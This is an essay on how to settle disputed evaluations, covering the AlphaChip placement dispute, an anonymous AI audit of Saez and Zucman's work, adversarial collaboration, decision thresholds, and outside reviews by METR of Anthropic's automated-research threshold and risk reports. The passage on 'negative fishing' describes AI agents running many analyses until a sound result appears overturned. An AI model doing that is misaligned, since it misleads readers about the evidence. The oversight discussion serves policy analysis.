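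No one in this dispute was neutral. Kahng helped create RePlAce, one of the programs AlphaChip was supposed to have beaten. According to Goldie and colleagues, Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software, and did not disclose that he had co-written the internal critique his article relied on. Markov's article now carries a notice that its publisher is investigating its content and disclosures. Google's researchers were defending their own paper. Inquirer's *Google faces internal battle over AI research on speeding chip design* reports that millions of dollars in government research grants could also be affected. These interests don't show that any measurement is wrong, but they matter more when readers can't repeat it.

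Chip design already had a way to compare rival placement programs. Madden (2026), a chip-design researcher at Binghamton University, describes yearly contests in which independent experts test the programs on the same designs and check the results. Madden told Communications of the ACM that if AlphaChip works, Google could run the benchmarks itself and astonish everyone. Google's researchers did report results on one public design in *Nature* and on a public contest set in a later paper. Markov objects that designs in that set have only a handful of macros, while harder public designs have hundreds.

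### An anonymous audit before an election

A second dispute shows how political loyalties can dominate a debate about research quality. Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman, economists at the University of California, Berkeley, study inequality, and supporters of wealth taxes often cite their work. In October 2026, an anonymous website, *Errors in the research of Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman*, published an AI audit of 138 papers. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each checked every paper separately, and a third agent then tried to refute their criticisms. The site lists 2,035 problems that the third agent did not refute, including 147 serious enough to change a headline number.

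On 28 October, six days before the US midterm elections, the economist Tyler Cowen publicised the audit in a blog post with the same title as the site, *Errors in the research of Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman* (Cowen 2026), and called for "a radical revaluation of this work". *The future of replications and peer review in the age of AI* (Kelkar 2026) describes the reaction. Elon Musk amplified the post. Zucman called its promotion a hit job and brought up Cowen's connection to the investor Peter Thiel. He also said his own code and data were public, whereas the auditor had shared neither. The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. argued that replications must themselves be replicable, and that the audit's failure to meet this standard was reason enough to ignore it.

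Pielke's rule is right for the totals but too strict for some of the individual criticisms. One concerns a proposed British wealth tax that Zucman and a co-author estimate would raise £10 billion. The auditor argues that they assumed people worth £100 million to £1 billion already pay 0.2% of their wealth in income tax, although the study they cite assumes 1.2%. Using that figure would reduce the estimate to about £8 billion. Anyone can check this criticism against both papers, no matter who raised it.

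Other entries are disagreements about assumptions. Saez and Zucman count corporate tax as paid entirely by shareholders, while government agencies assign part of it to workers and other investors. The auditor estimates that under the agencies' rules, the top 1%'s tax rate would have fallen by 8 to 10 percentage points since 1950, instead of 13. That estimate is useful, but calling Saez and Zucman's assumption an error presumes an answer to a question economists still argue about.

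The site's most damaging figure is that 97% of the major and moderate errors with a clear direction exaggerate the paper's claim (703, against 19 that understate it). The authors may favour their own conclusions, or the grading may have produced the imbalance. The third agent graded each problem by how far it undermined the paper's headline claim, and a mistake that made the claim too weak would hardly undermine it. Running the same procedure on work by economists who reach the opposite conclusions would help to distinguish these explanations.

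The totals also need a baseline. *AIs vs. humans in economics papers* (Cowen, 2026) cites a test in which The Economist and the company Refine used AI models to check 100 random papers from leading economics journals. The models flagged 4,158 issues, or about 42 per paper, compared with about 15 per paper in the anonymous audit. But the test found a grave error in only one paper in ten, while the audit reports a serious one in 69% of papers. The two checks used different definitions, and a person reviewed the serious errors in Refine's, so nobody can tell from these numbers whether Saez and Zucman's work is better or worse than average.

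When checking is easy, it can produce false accusations as well as true ones. *Replication reflections*, a set of notes on the subject, warns of "negative fishing", in which a critic tries many analyses until one makes the original result disappear. If each analysis has an independent 5% chance of wrongly seeming to overturn a sound result, a critic who tries 20 has a 64% chance of at least one false success. A critic who tries 50, which an AI agent can do in an afternoon, has a 92% chance. *Replication reflections* therefore recommends that critics justify a new analysis in advance. They could show that the new analysis works better even under the original study's assumptions, or that it works under both those assumptions and a plausible alternative. Failing that, they should show that the alternative assumptions are more plausible. In the corporate tax example, the auditor would have to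 argue for the agencies' rules rather than merely apply them.

In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) ran the same open-source procedure on 4,452 sets of published data and code from five journals, so it would be hard to accuse them of choosing a political target. The procedure flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices. The researchers signed their work and disclosed that Schwartz was a contractor for Anthropic.

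### Seven safeguards

People who expect to disagree can take the following steps, in this order.

| Safeguard | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| 1. Agree on the standard before anyone has results | Each side choosing the measure it happens to win |
| 2. Record each side's predictions | Either side saying afterwards that it expected the result all along |
| 3. Choose evaluators with different views, and disclose those views | Readers dismissing the result as the work of one camp |
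| 4. Give independent people access to the system and data | Everyone having to trust the developer |
| 5. Publish the records, including failures | Selective reporting, and mistakes nobody can trace |
| 6. Have a third party run hidden tests | Developers tuning a system to the test |
| 7. Name a panel for unclear cases | Deadlock, or the more powerful side deciding |

The standard should specify how much evidence is enough. If two chip-design methods are equally good, there is still a one in 16 chance that one of them will win on all five designs in a test, so five wins out of five would not meet the usual 5% significance threshold. With 20 designs and no ties, 15 wins would meet it. Both sides should also agree beforehand on the computing budget, the amount of pre-training and the software version, because Google and San Diego argued about these afterwards.

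Predictions are most useful as probabilities. Suppose Google's researchers give AlphaChip an 80% chance of winning at least 15 of the 20 designs, and its critics give it 10%. If AlphaChip succeeds, an observer who had trusted both sides equally should consider the researchers' view eight times as likely as the critics' (0.8 / 0.1). If it fails, the critics' view becomes 4.5 times as likely (0.9 / 0.2). If both sides had said 50%, the result could not favour either, and they should look for a different test before spending money on this one. The shadow evaluation included such forecasts, but they came from its own collaborators rather than from two opposing camps.

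Kirgis and colleagues don't think an evaluation of open-ended research can be unbiased, because people have to choose the questions and interpret the logs. They recommend that each team include people with different views and that different teams run such evaluations. They also advise teams to disclose their positions and report their disagreements instead of settling on one interpretation. Readers can't tell from disclosure alone how much an evaluator's views changed the result.

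Comparing several teams can reveal how evaluators differ. Brodeur (2026) describes a large project to recheck published research, in which six independent teams tested 12 hypotheses, chosen in advance, about what makes results robust. More experienced checkers found lower robustness. This shows that the choice of evaluator can affect the answer, though it doesn't show which checkers were right.

Independent access can be partial. For example, METR examined Anthropic's internal records, although Anthropic then redacted much of the evidence. A chip company could let an outside engineer run rival programs on its private designs and publish only the scores. Readers would still have to trust the engineer, but an engineer chosen by both sides would be easier to trust than either side.

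The records should cover everything the evaluators tried. In *Editorial Screening when Science is Cheap*, dyb argues that once automation makes evidence easy to produce, researchers should commit in advance to a set of analyses, not just one hypothesis, and reviewers should audit the full record. The anonymous auditor could have published the prompts, the code and the criticisms that the third agent rejected. If that agent rejected half of the criticisms, readers would want to know why it kept the rest.

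Hidden tests would also address a concern Markov raised about Google's pre-trained model. Google released the model without saying which chips it was trained on, so its training data might include the public designs. That data can't include designs that a third party creates after the model is fixed.

The panel rules on questions that nobody foresaw. Goldie and colleagues note that RePlAce produced no result on two of the six cases in San Diego's first study, and AlphaChip's training sometimes failed in the second. The panel would have to decide whether such a failure counts as a loss or as a reason to try again. Both sides should choose its members before the test, and the members should publish the reasons for their rulings. If possible, they should rule without knowing which system failed.

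### A shared yardstick and what it left out

AI researchers have long used hidden tests as part of the common task method, in which rival teams work on the same problem and a third party scores their systems on data the teams have not seen.

*From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) traces the method's history through interviews, archives and computational analysis. From the 1950s, the US government gave AI researchers large grants with little oversight and let them judge their own progress. Rival camps disagreed about basic questions and had no shared way to compare results. Funding shrank in the 1980s after their projects fell short of early promises. The government then steered the field towards measurable progress on tasks of military and commercial interest.

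Speech recognition is a good example. Different teams' programs transcribed the same recordings, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology scored the transcripts. If the correct transcript has N words, and a program gets S of them wrong, leaves out D and adds I that nobody said, then

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

If a system transcribes a 100-word recording with eight words wrong, three missing and one extra, its word error rate is 12%. Researchers with opposite theories of how people understand speech could still agree that 12% was better than 15%. According to Koch and Peterson, this kind of scoring gave the field clear signals of progress and let it absorb new talent quickly.

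They argue that it also produced an "epistemic monoculture", in which nearly everybody works on ever-larger deep learning models. The scores measured only the accuracy of predictions, not other qualities such as whether anyone could explain how a system worked or how much electricity it used. Researchers had little reason to spend years on an unfamiliar approach, because it would often score badly at first against one that thousands of people had refined.

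The narrowing is easier to establish than its cause. Koch and Peterson also credit large datasets, faster computers and investment by technology companies, any of which could have favoured deep learning without benchmarks. They acknowledge that the monoculture has been extraordinarily productive. Their history ends in 2021, and AI's results since then make it harder to argue that the narrowing was a mistake. Still, the warning applies more strongly to research in general, where work can do well on any one of truth, novelty, importance and understanding while doing badly on the others. If a funder scored AI research agents only on solved problems, developers would have little reason to build agents that explain their solutions. Scoring several qualities separately would reduce this problem, but someone would then have to decide how much each one counts.

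### Rival theories of consciousness

Adversarial collaboration is better suited to questions without an obvious score. Researchers with opposing views design a study together and agree beforehand on what each result would mean. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted the idea as an alternative to exchanges of angry replies.

The best-known recent example is the Cogitate Consortium's study, published in *Nature* in 2025, which tested two theories of consciousness. According to global neuronal workspace theory, a person becomes conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, and the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, plays an important role. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with how a system's parts form a unified whole, and its advocates expect to find consciousness mainly towards the back of the brain.

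Advocates of integrated information theory and workspace theory helped choose predictions that could fail. Researchers committed to neither theory then showed images to 256 people and recorded their brain activity in three ways. Integrated information theorists had predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronised for as long as a person saw an image, but the researchers did not find this. Workspace theorists had predicted a burst of activity in the prefrontal cortex when the image disappeared, which was mostly absent. Each theory also had some successes.

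Both sides had accepted the tests in advance, so neither could easily dismiss the failures as a rival's bad experiment. But the study did not end the dispute. In September 2023, after the consortium had presented its first results but before *Nature* published them, more than 100 researchers signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. They argued that the experiments had not tested the theory's central ideas, and they objected to media coverage that treated the theory as well established.

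The signatories were right that a prediction can fail or succeed without being strong evidence for or against the theory behind it. Integrated information theory is about how a system is organised, and predicting synchrony at the back of the brain from it takes further assumptions. If the prediction fails, an advocate can give up one of those assumptions and keep the theory. This is a reason to demand better tests, but calling the theory "pseudoscience" did not provide one. The letter also shows a limit of adversarial collaboration, since people who never agreed to the test don't have to accept its result.

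Future collaborations could reduce both problems. Before the experiment, each side should say how much its confidence in the whole theory would fall if a particular prediction failed. If the answer is "hardly at all", the prediction is a poor test. The organisers should also invite people who think the question itself is badly posed, since they are the most likely to reject the answer. In a study of AI research agents, they might include a scientist who doubts that papers are the right thing to evaluate and another who expects the agent to fail.

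### What a better design can settle

A well-designed evaluation can settle a dispute about what a particular system does under stated conditions. Without agreeing on anyone's motives, Google and its critics could find out whether AlphaChip, with a fixed computing budget, produces shorter wires than a named commercial program on 20 new designs. Saez, Zucman and the auditor could similarly check whether a published number follows from the published data. The loser might still complain, but would have to explain why a test that seemed fair before the results now seems unfair.

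Some factual disputes about the past will probably stay open. A new test of AlphaChip can't show how carefully Google's engineers ran the competing programs in 2020. Answering that would require the original records, and if Google no longer has them, the most anyone can do is test the same versions again.

Where people disagree about values or basic assumptions, an evaluation can only narrow the dispute. Suppose a test showed that AlphaChip makes wires 3% shorter but needs 50 times as much computing. A company that makes millions of chips might pay for that, while a small one would not. More checks of the Saez and Zucman papers could show how much of the fall in the top tax rate depends on the assumption about who pays corporate tax. Economists would still disagree about who does, and voters about how much the rich should pay, but they would no longer need to argue about whether that figure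 is 13 points or 8.

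## Making policy when the evaluation is disputed

A regulator or research funder often has to decide before the experts agree. Waiting for them to agree is also a decision, because it leaves the existing rules in force. How probable a claim must be to justify action depends on the consequences of being wrong as well as on the evidence.

### How likely is likely enough

Suppose the question is whether a new AI system needs stronger safeguards. Let p be the probability that it does, C the cost of imposing them needlessly, and M the cost of failing to impose them when the system needs them. On average, acting costs (1 − p)C and not acting costs pM, so acting is the better choice when

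p > C / (C + M)

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. If C is 1 and M is 9, it is 1/10, or 10%. An official who accepts those values should impose the safeguards even if there is an 80% chance that the system doesn't need them. M should include only the harm that the safeguards would prevent, minus what they would cost.

Two people who agree about the evidence can still reach opposite decisions. Suppose both put p at 20%. One uses damage values of 1 and 9, which give a break-even probability of 10%, and decides to act. The other thinks needlessly delaying a useful system would do three times as much damage, so C is 3. That raises the break-even probability to 3 / 12, or 25%, and this person decides to wait. Another evaluation of the system won't settle their disagreement unless it moves p below 10% or above 25%. People who disagree about the evidence can also reach the same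 decision. If the break-even probability is 10%, someone who puts p at 15% and someone who puts it at 70% should both act, so they don't need to agree on p.

The same arithmetic indicates when another test is worth waiting for. Suppose that p is 20%, the costs are 1 and 9, and a test flags 80% of dangerous systems but also 20% of safe ones. Acting without the test has an expected cost of 0.8. An official who acts only when the test flags a system will restrict a safe one 16% of the time and miss a dangerous one 4% of the time, for an expected cost of

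0.16 × 1 + 0.04 × 9 = 0.52

The test is worth running if its expense and any harm done during the wait total less than 0.28. But if p had started at 50%, a clean result would still have left it at 20%. The official would have acted whatever the test found, so there would have been no reason to wait.

Nobody has a reliable figure for M when the possible harm is a catastrophe, but an official can still work out what a decision implies about M. For example, refusing to act when p is 20% makes sense only if M is at most four times C. Other people can then judge whether that ratio is believable.

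### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

A dispute over a risk report that Anthropic published in August 2026 shows how much can depend on a threshold's wording. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, includes a threshold for AI that automates AI research. Anthropic considers it met in either of two cases:

1. Its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five.
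2. AI progress has accelerated dramatically, for reasons that probably relate to automated research.

The second case also requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" its models' overall capabilities to improve at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. The pace of improvement must also be double the fastest Anthropic has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. And it must be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

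Doubling the pace of progress means making two years' worth of progress in one. If computing power and better algorithms each used to contribute a threefold gain a year, a normal year brought a ninefold gain. A year at double the pace would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), not an 18-fold one.

In the August report, Anthropic concluded that it had not met the threshold, though SiliconANGLE quotes the company as "less confident in this assessment" than before. METR reviewed the section on automated research with access to a private version of the report. It agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. These two judgements are compatible because the threshold is meant to give warning before the risk becomes high.

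The two organisations also disagreed less than this suggests. Zinner (2026) writes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that most of the relevant researchers at both leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not yet crossed the threshold. Much of the disagreement was about how Anthropic had described its uncertainty. The public report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it also considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

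Suppose the best estimate was 1.97, with a standard error of 0.3, which would be quite precise for a measurement of this kind. There would then be about a 46% chance that the true figure was above 2. "Less than 2" describes the estimate correctly but gives readers little idea that the true figure could easily be higher than 2.

Doubting that a threshold has been crossed is also a poor reason not to act. Someone who finds a crossing plausible but doubts it might put the probability anywhere from 10% to 50%. If acting needlessly has a loss of 1 and failing to act when needed has a loss of 9, the break-even probability is 10%, so that whole range is at or above it. The actual losses depend on what the threshold triggers. Anthropic plans to keep comprehensive logs of critical AI development, use AI to search them for security threats, test its models' alignment more systematically and pursue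 ambitious security research. It does not commit to halting development. These measures are much less burdensome than a halt would be, so it makes sense to start them at a fairly low probability.

METR had given a similarly divided verdict on the previous report, from February. It agreed with the report that the risk was very low, but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish this. Anthropic had even counted one missing survey answer as a "no". METR agreed largely because of later evidence, including the lack of any public report that the model had automated research in a key field. A policymaker who asks only whether a reviewer agrees with a report's conclusion would miss that the reviewer found its evidence inadequate.

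On 10 November, Anthropic told prospective investors in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold. It based this judgment on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current models. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The filing gives no date for the expected acceleration and no estimate of its size, so outsiders can't check the forecast behind the decision.

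### What a clearer threshold would say

Anthropic has reworded this threshold twice since February. The first version referred to compressing two years of AI progress from 2018–2024 into one. According to Anthropic's change log, readers could have taken this to mean either doubled progress or doubled researcher productivity, and a revision in April specified progress. A second revision took effect on 8 July, a week before the date of the model assessment in the August report. Both changes may have been improvements, but when a company rewords a threshold it is approaching, readers can't easily tell whether a verdict reflects the facts or the new wording. Applying both the old and new versions in one report would solve this.

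Several difficulties remain in the current version. Nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would progress without AI. The policy does not name an index of "aggregate" capabilities, although the choice of analysis alone moved METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration between 1.1 and 2.9. "Expect" comes with no date or probability, and "plausible" and "substantially" leave room for honest people to disagree. A clearer threshold would specify the following (the numbers are only examples):

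1. **Measure.** A named index that includes unreleased models, each dated from when most employees could first use it.
2. **Baseline.** The average pace from March 2024 to October 2025, as a fixed number.
3. **Confidence.** At least a 20% chance that the pace has doubled or will do so within six months.
4. **Cause.** Automation counts as the cause unless the developer shows that extra staff and computing power explain the change.
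5. **Response.** Particular safeguards that begin within 30 days.

A fixed baseline would be imperfect because Anthropic's researchers were already using AI in those months, which would make a doubling harder to reach. Still, everyone could calculate the ratio in the same way, and a lower confidence level could compensate for the harder target.

Anthropic reasonably defends its looser wording by arguing that AI is changing too fast for anyone to specify the right evaluations in advance. Naming an index also gives developers a reason to tune their models to it. A policy could therefore let an outside reviewer declare the threshold met on evidence other than the index. Chan and colleagues suggest watching for a simultaneous rise in the use of AI for high-stakes decisions and in defects found in AI-produced research. This would be evidence of what they call an oversight gap, the difference between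 how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets.

Anthropic acknowledges that it may be sensible to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds with less demanding responses. For example, an estimated pace of 1.5 times the baseline could trigger an outside review, and twice the baseline could trigger the full set of safeguards. The review might often be unnecessary, but it takes little enough effort that some false alarms are acceptable.

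### Who should judge

Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. They have the best access to the evidence, but a developer bears different shares of the harm from the two kinds of error. Suppose a needless delay does 1 unit of harm to society and a failure to act does 9. If the developer bears all of the first harm but only a ninth of the second, the two are equal for it. Its break-even probability is then 50% instead of 10%, and even a perfectly honest estimate of p would not correct this.

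Under the policy, Anthropic's own verdict also determines whether anyone else has to check it. A full outside review is required only if Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed the threshold and if the public report omits information important for judging the risk. Anthropic has invited reviews that were not required, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has some oversight of the company, can demand one. But sceptics have most reason to want a review when Anthropic has concluded that the threshold is not met.

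An outside evaluator has less at stake, but its independence depends on the terms it works under. For its September evaluation of the model Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) wrote a summary that Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final text. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, though it made no redactions. The November terms were better because METR could disclose whether Anthropic's redactions affected its findings.

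The right to publish a disagreement is valuable, but an evaluator with no other power can't force a company to supply records or act on the findings, and it needs the company's permission to evaluate again. A government can compel disclosure, compare several companies and impose penalties. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full METR report and whatever else the company knows. But a government agency may lack expertise, and its officials have biases too. If voters blame an official for every disaster but hardly notice the benefits lost to delay, the official might count only a tenth of those lost benefits but all of the harm from a disaster. The break-even probability would then be 0.1 / 9.1, or about 1%.

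By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, none of which had become law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Provisions that bear on evaluation | Possible weakness |
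|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Developer and regulator may dispute what a model has to pass |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Government approval before an advanced model's release | Approval comes too late for models already in use inside a company |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside AI companies, and power to require limits on how fast capabilities grow | Most measures would take 18 months to start |

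When the evidence is unclear, the MONITOR Act's approval requirement would keep an advanced model unreleased until the government was satisfied, whereas a regulator with only the power to block would have to make a case against the model. Requiring approval suits harms with a low break-even probability. But a company can use a model for research without releasing it. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had no plans to release an internal "Model 2" that appeared to be more powerful than its best public model. The regulator's general power to block dangerous models might cover this case, but an approval process tied to release would not.

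The SAFE AI Act's evaluators would be better able to see such models, and they would have legal backing, whereas METR had only permission. The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties, so developers would bear more of the cost of that harm. The 18-month delay is a serious drawback. If progress continues at about twice its former pace, as METR estimated for Anthropic, that period will bring as much change as three years used to.

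Whichever proposal passes, the regulator should separate estimating the probability p from judging how bad each kind of wrong decision would be. Independent evaluators, chosen with the usual safeguards against bias, would make the estimate and publish it as a range. An accountable public body would make the judgment, and publish the resulting break-even probability before it sees the estimate. The developer would supply the evidence and could publish a reply. Critics could challenge the evaluators over the facts and the public body over its judgment.

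### Trying out policies for science

Most mistakes in science policy are relatively easy to reverse, because a funder can close a programme that isn't working. Acting unnecessarily therefore does little harm, and it is reasonable to start before the evidence is settled. Researchers are already adopting AI without waiting for that evidence. *Charting a Course for AI in Science*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, cites a 2025 survey in which 58% of researchers used AI tools, up from 37% a year earlier, while only 27% felt adequately trained. The article calls for more money to evaluate AI on research tasks, and for lasting forums where scientists can compare what they learn.

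One policy is to pay laboratories to test AI-generated ideas, which are now produced faster than they can be checked. Google DeepMind recommends opening public laboratories to outside researchers who want to test computer-generated hypotheses. The US National Science Foundation has put $100 million towards a network of automated laboratories. Google DeepMind has an interest in the policy because it makes the agents that would supply many of the hypotheses, but there is a real shortage of laboratory time.

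A funder could find out whether the policy works by setting aside part of the laboratory time for a comparison. It would draw AI and human hypotheses at random from those submitted, hide their origin from the laboratory, and count how many of each are confirmed by the experiment and a later replication. If 10% of the human ideas and 20% of the AI ideas are true, the funder would need to test about 200 of each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It should check costs and waiting times after one year, and confirmed results after three. If the AI ideas produce no more confirmed results for the same money, the funder should stop reserving time for them, though the facilities might still be worth keeping for human ideas.

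Giving independent scientists access to the systems can speed up research and provide independent evaluation. Google DeepMind supports wide access for both reasons and already gives some independent scientists access to Co-Scientist and money for laboratory tests. When too many people apply, a funder should choose among the qualified applicants by lottery. Comparing the winners with the losers would then show what access adds, without the bias that arises when the most ambitious scientists adopt AI first.

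A funder should measure separately how well the scheme supports evaluation. It could count the published independent tests, including unfavourable ones, and how often they contradict the developer's results. Scientists can't provide a credible check if the developer can veto publication or change the model halfway through a study, so the agreement should forbid both. The funder should review the scheme every six months, because even a careful evaluation of a model that nobody uses any more does little to help a laboratory choose one today.

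Conferences and journals can also change their rules. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, adopted experimental rules for 2027 because AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The rules, described in *Explaining the New Policies* (STOC 2027 program committee, 2026), limit each author to five submissions. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and each needs a video in which an author explains the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

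The limit of five papers per author has not kept submissions down. The conference's public list showed 1,665 in November, compared with about 800 in recent years. There might have been more without the limit, but it restrains only people who would have submitted more than five papers, so the total can still rise if more people submit. To judge the limit's effect, the committee should ask authors how many papers they held back and compare the number of reviews per referee with previous years.

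The video is a more interesting experiment, because it tests whether an author understands the paper. But an author could read out an explanation that an AI wrote. To check, the committee could ask a random sample of authors unexpected questions and see whether those with the clearest videos give the best answers. If they don't, a short live interview would be better, though more expensive. The UK's Medical Research Council has reinstated interviews for shortlisted grant applicants, and Google DeepMind warns that such changes may favour established scientists.

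Publishing the authors' names carries a similar risk, because referees will now know who wrote each paper. The committee should compare the share of accepted papers by little-known authors with the share in earlier years. It can review the workload, the interviews and the acceptances before the 2028 call for papers. Errors in accepted proofs take longer to surface, so the committee should count those after two years and drop the video requirement if it has caught few papers that ordinary refereeing would have missed.
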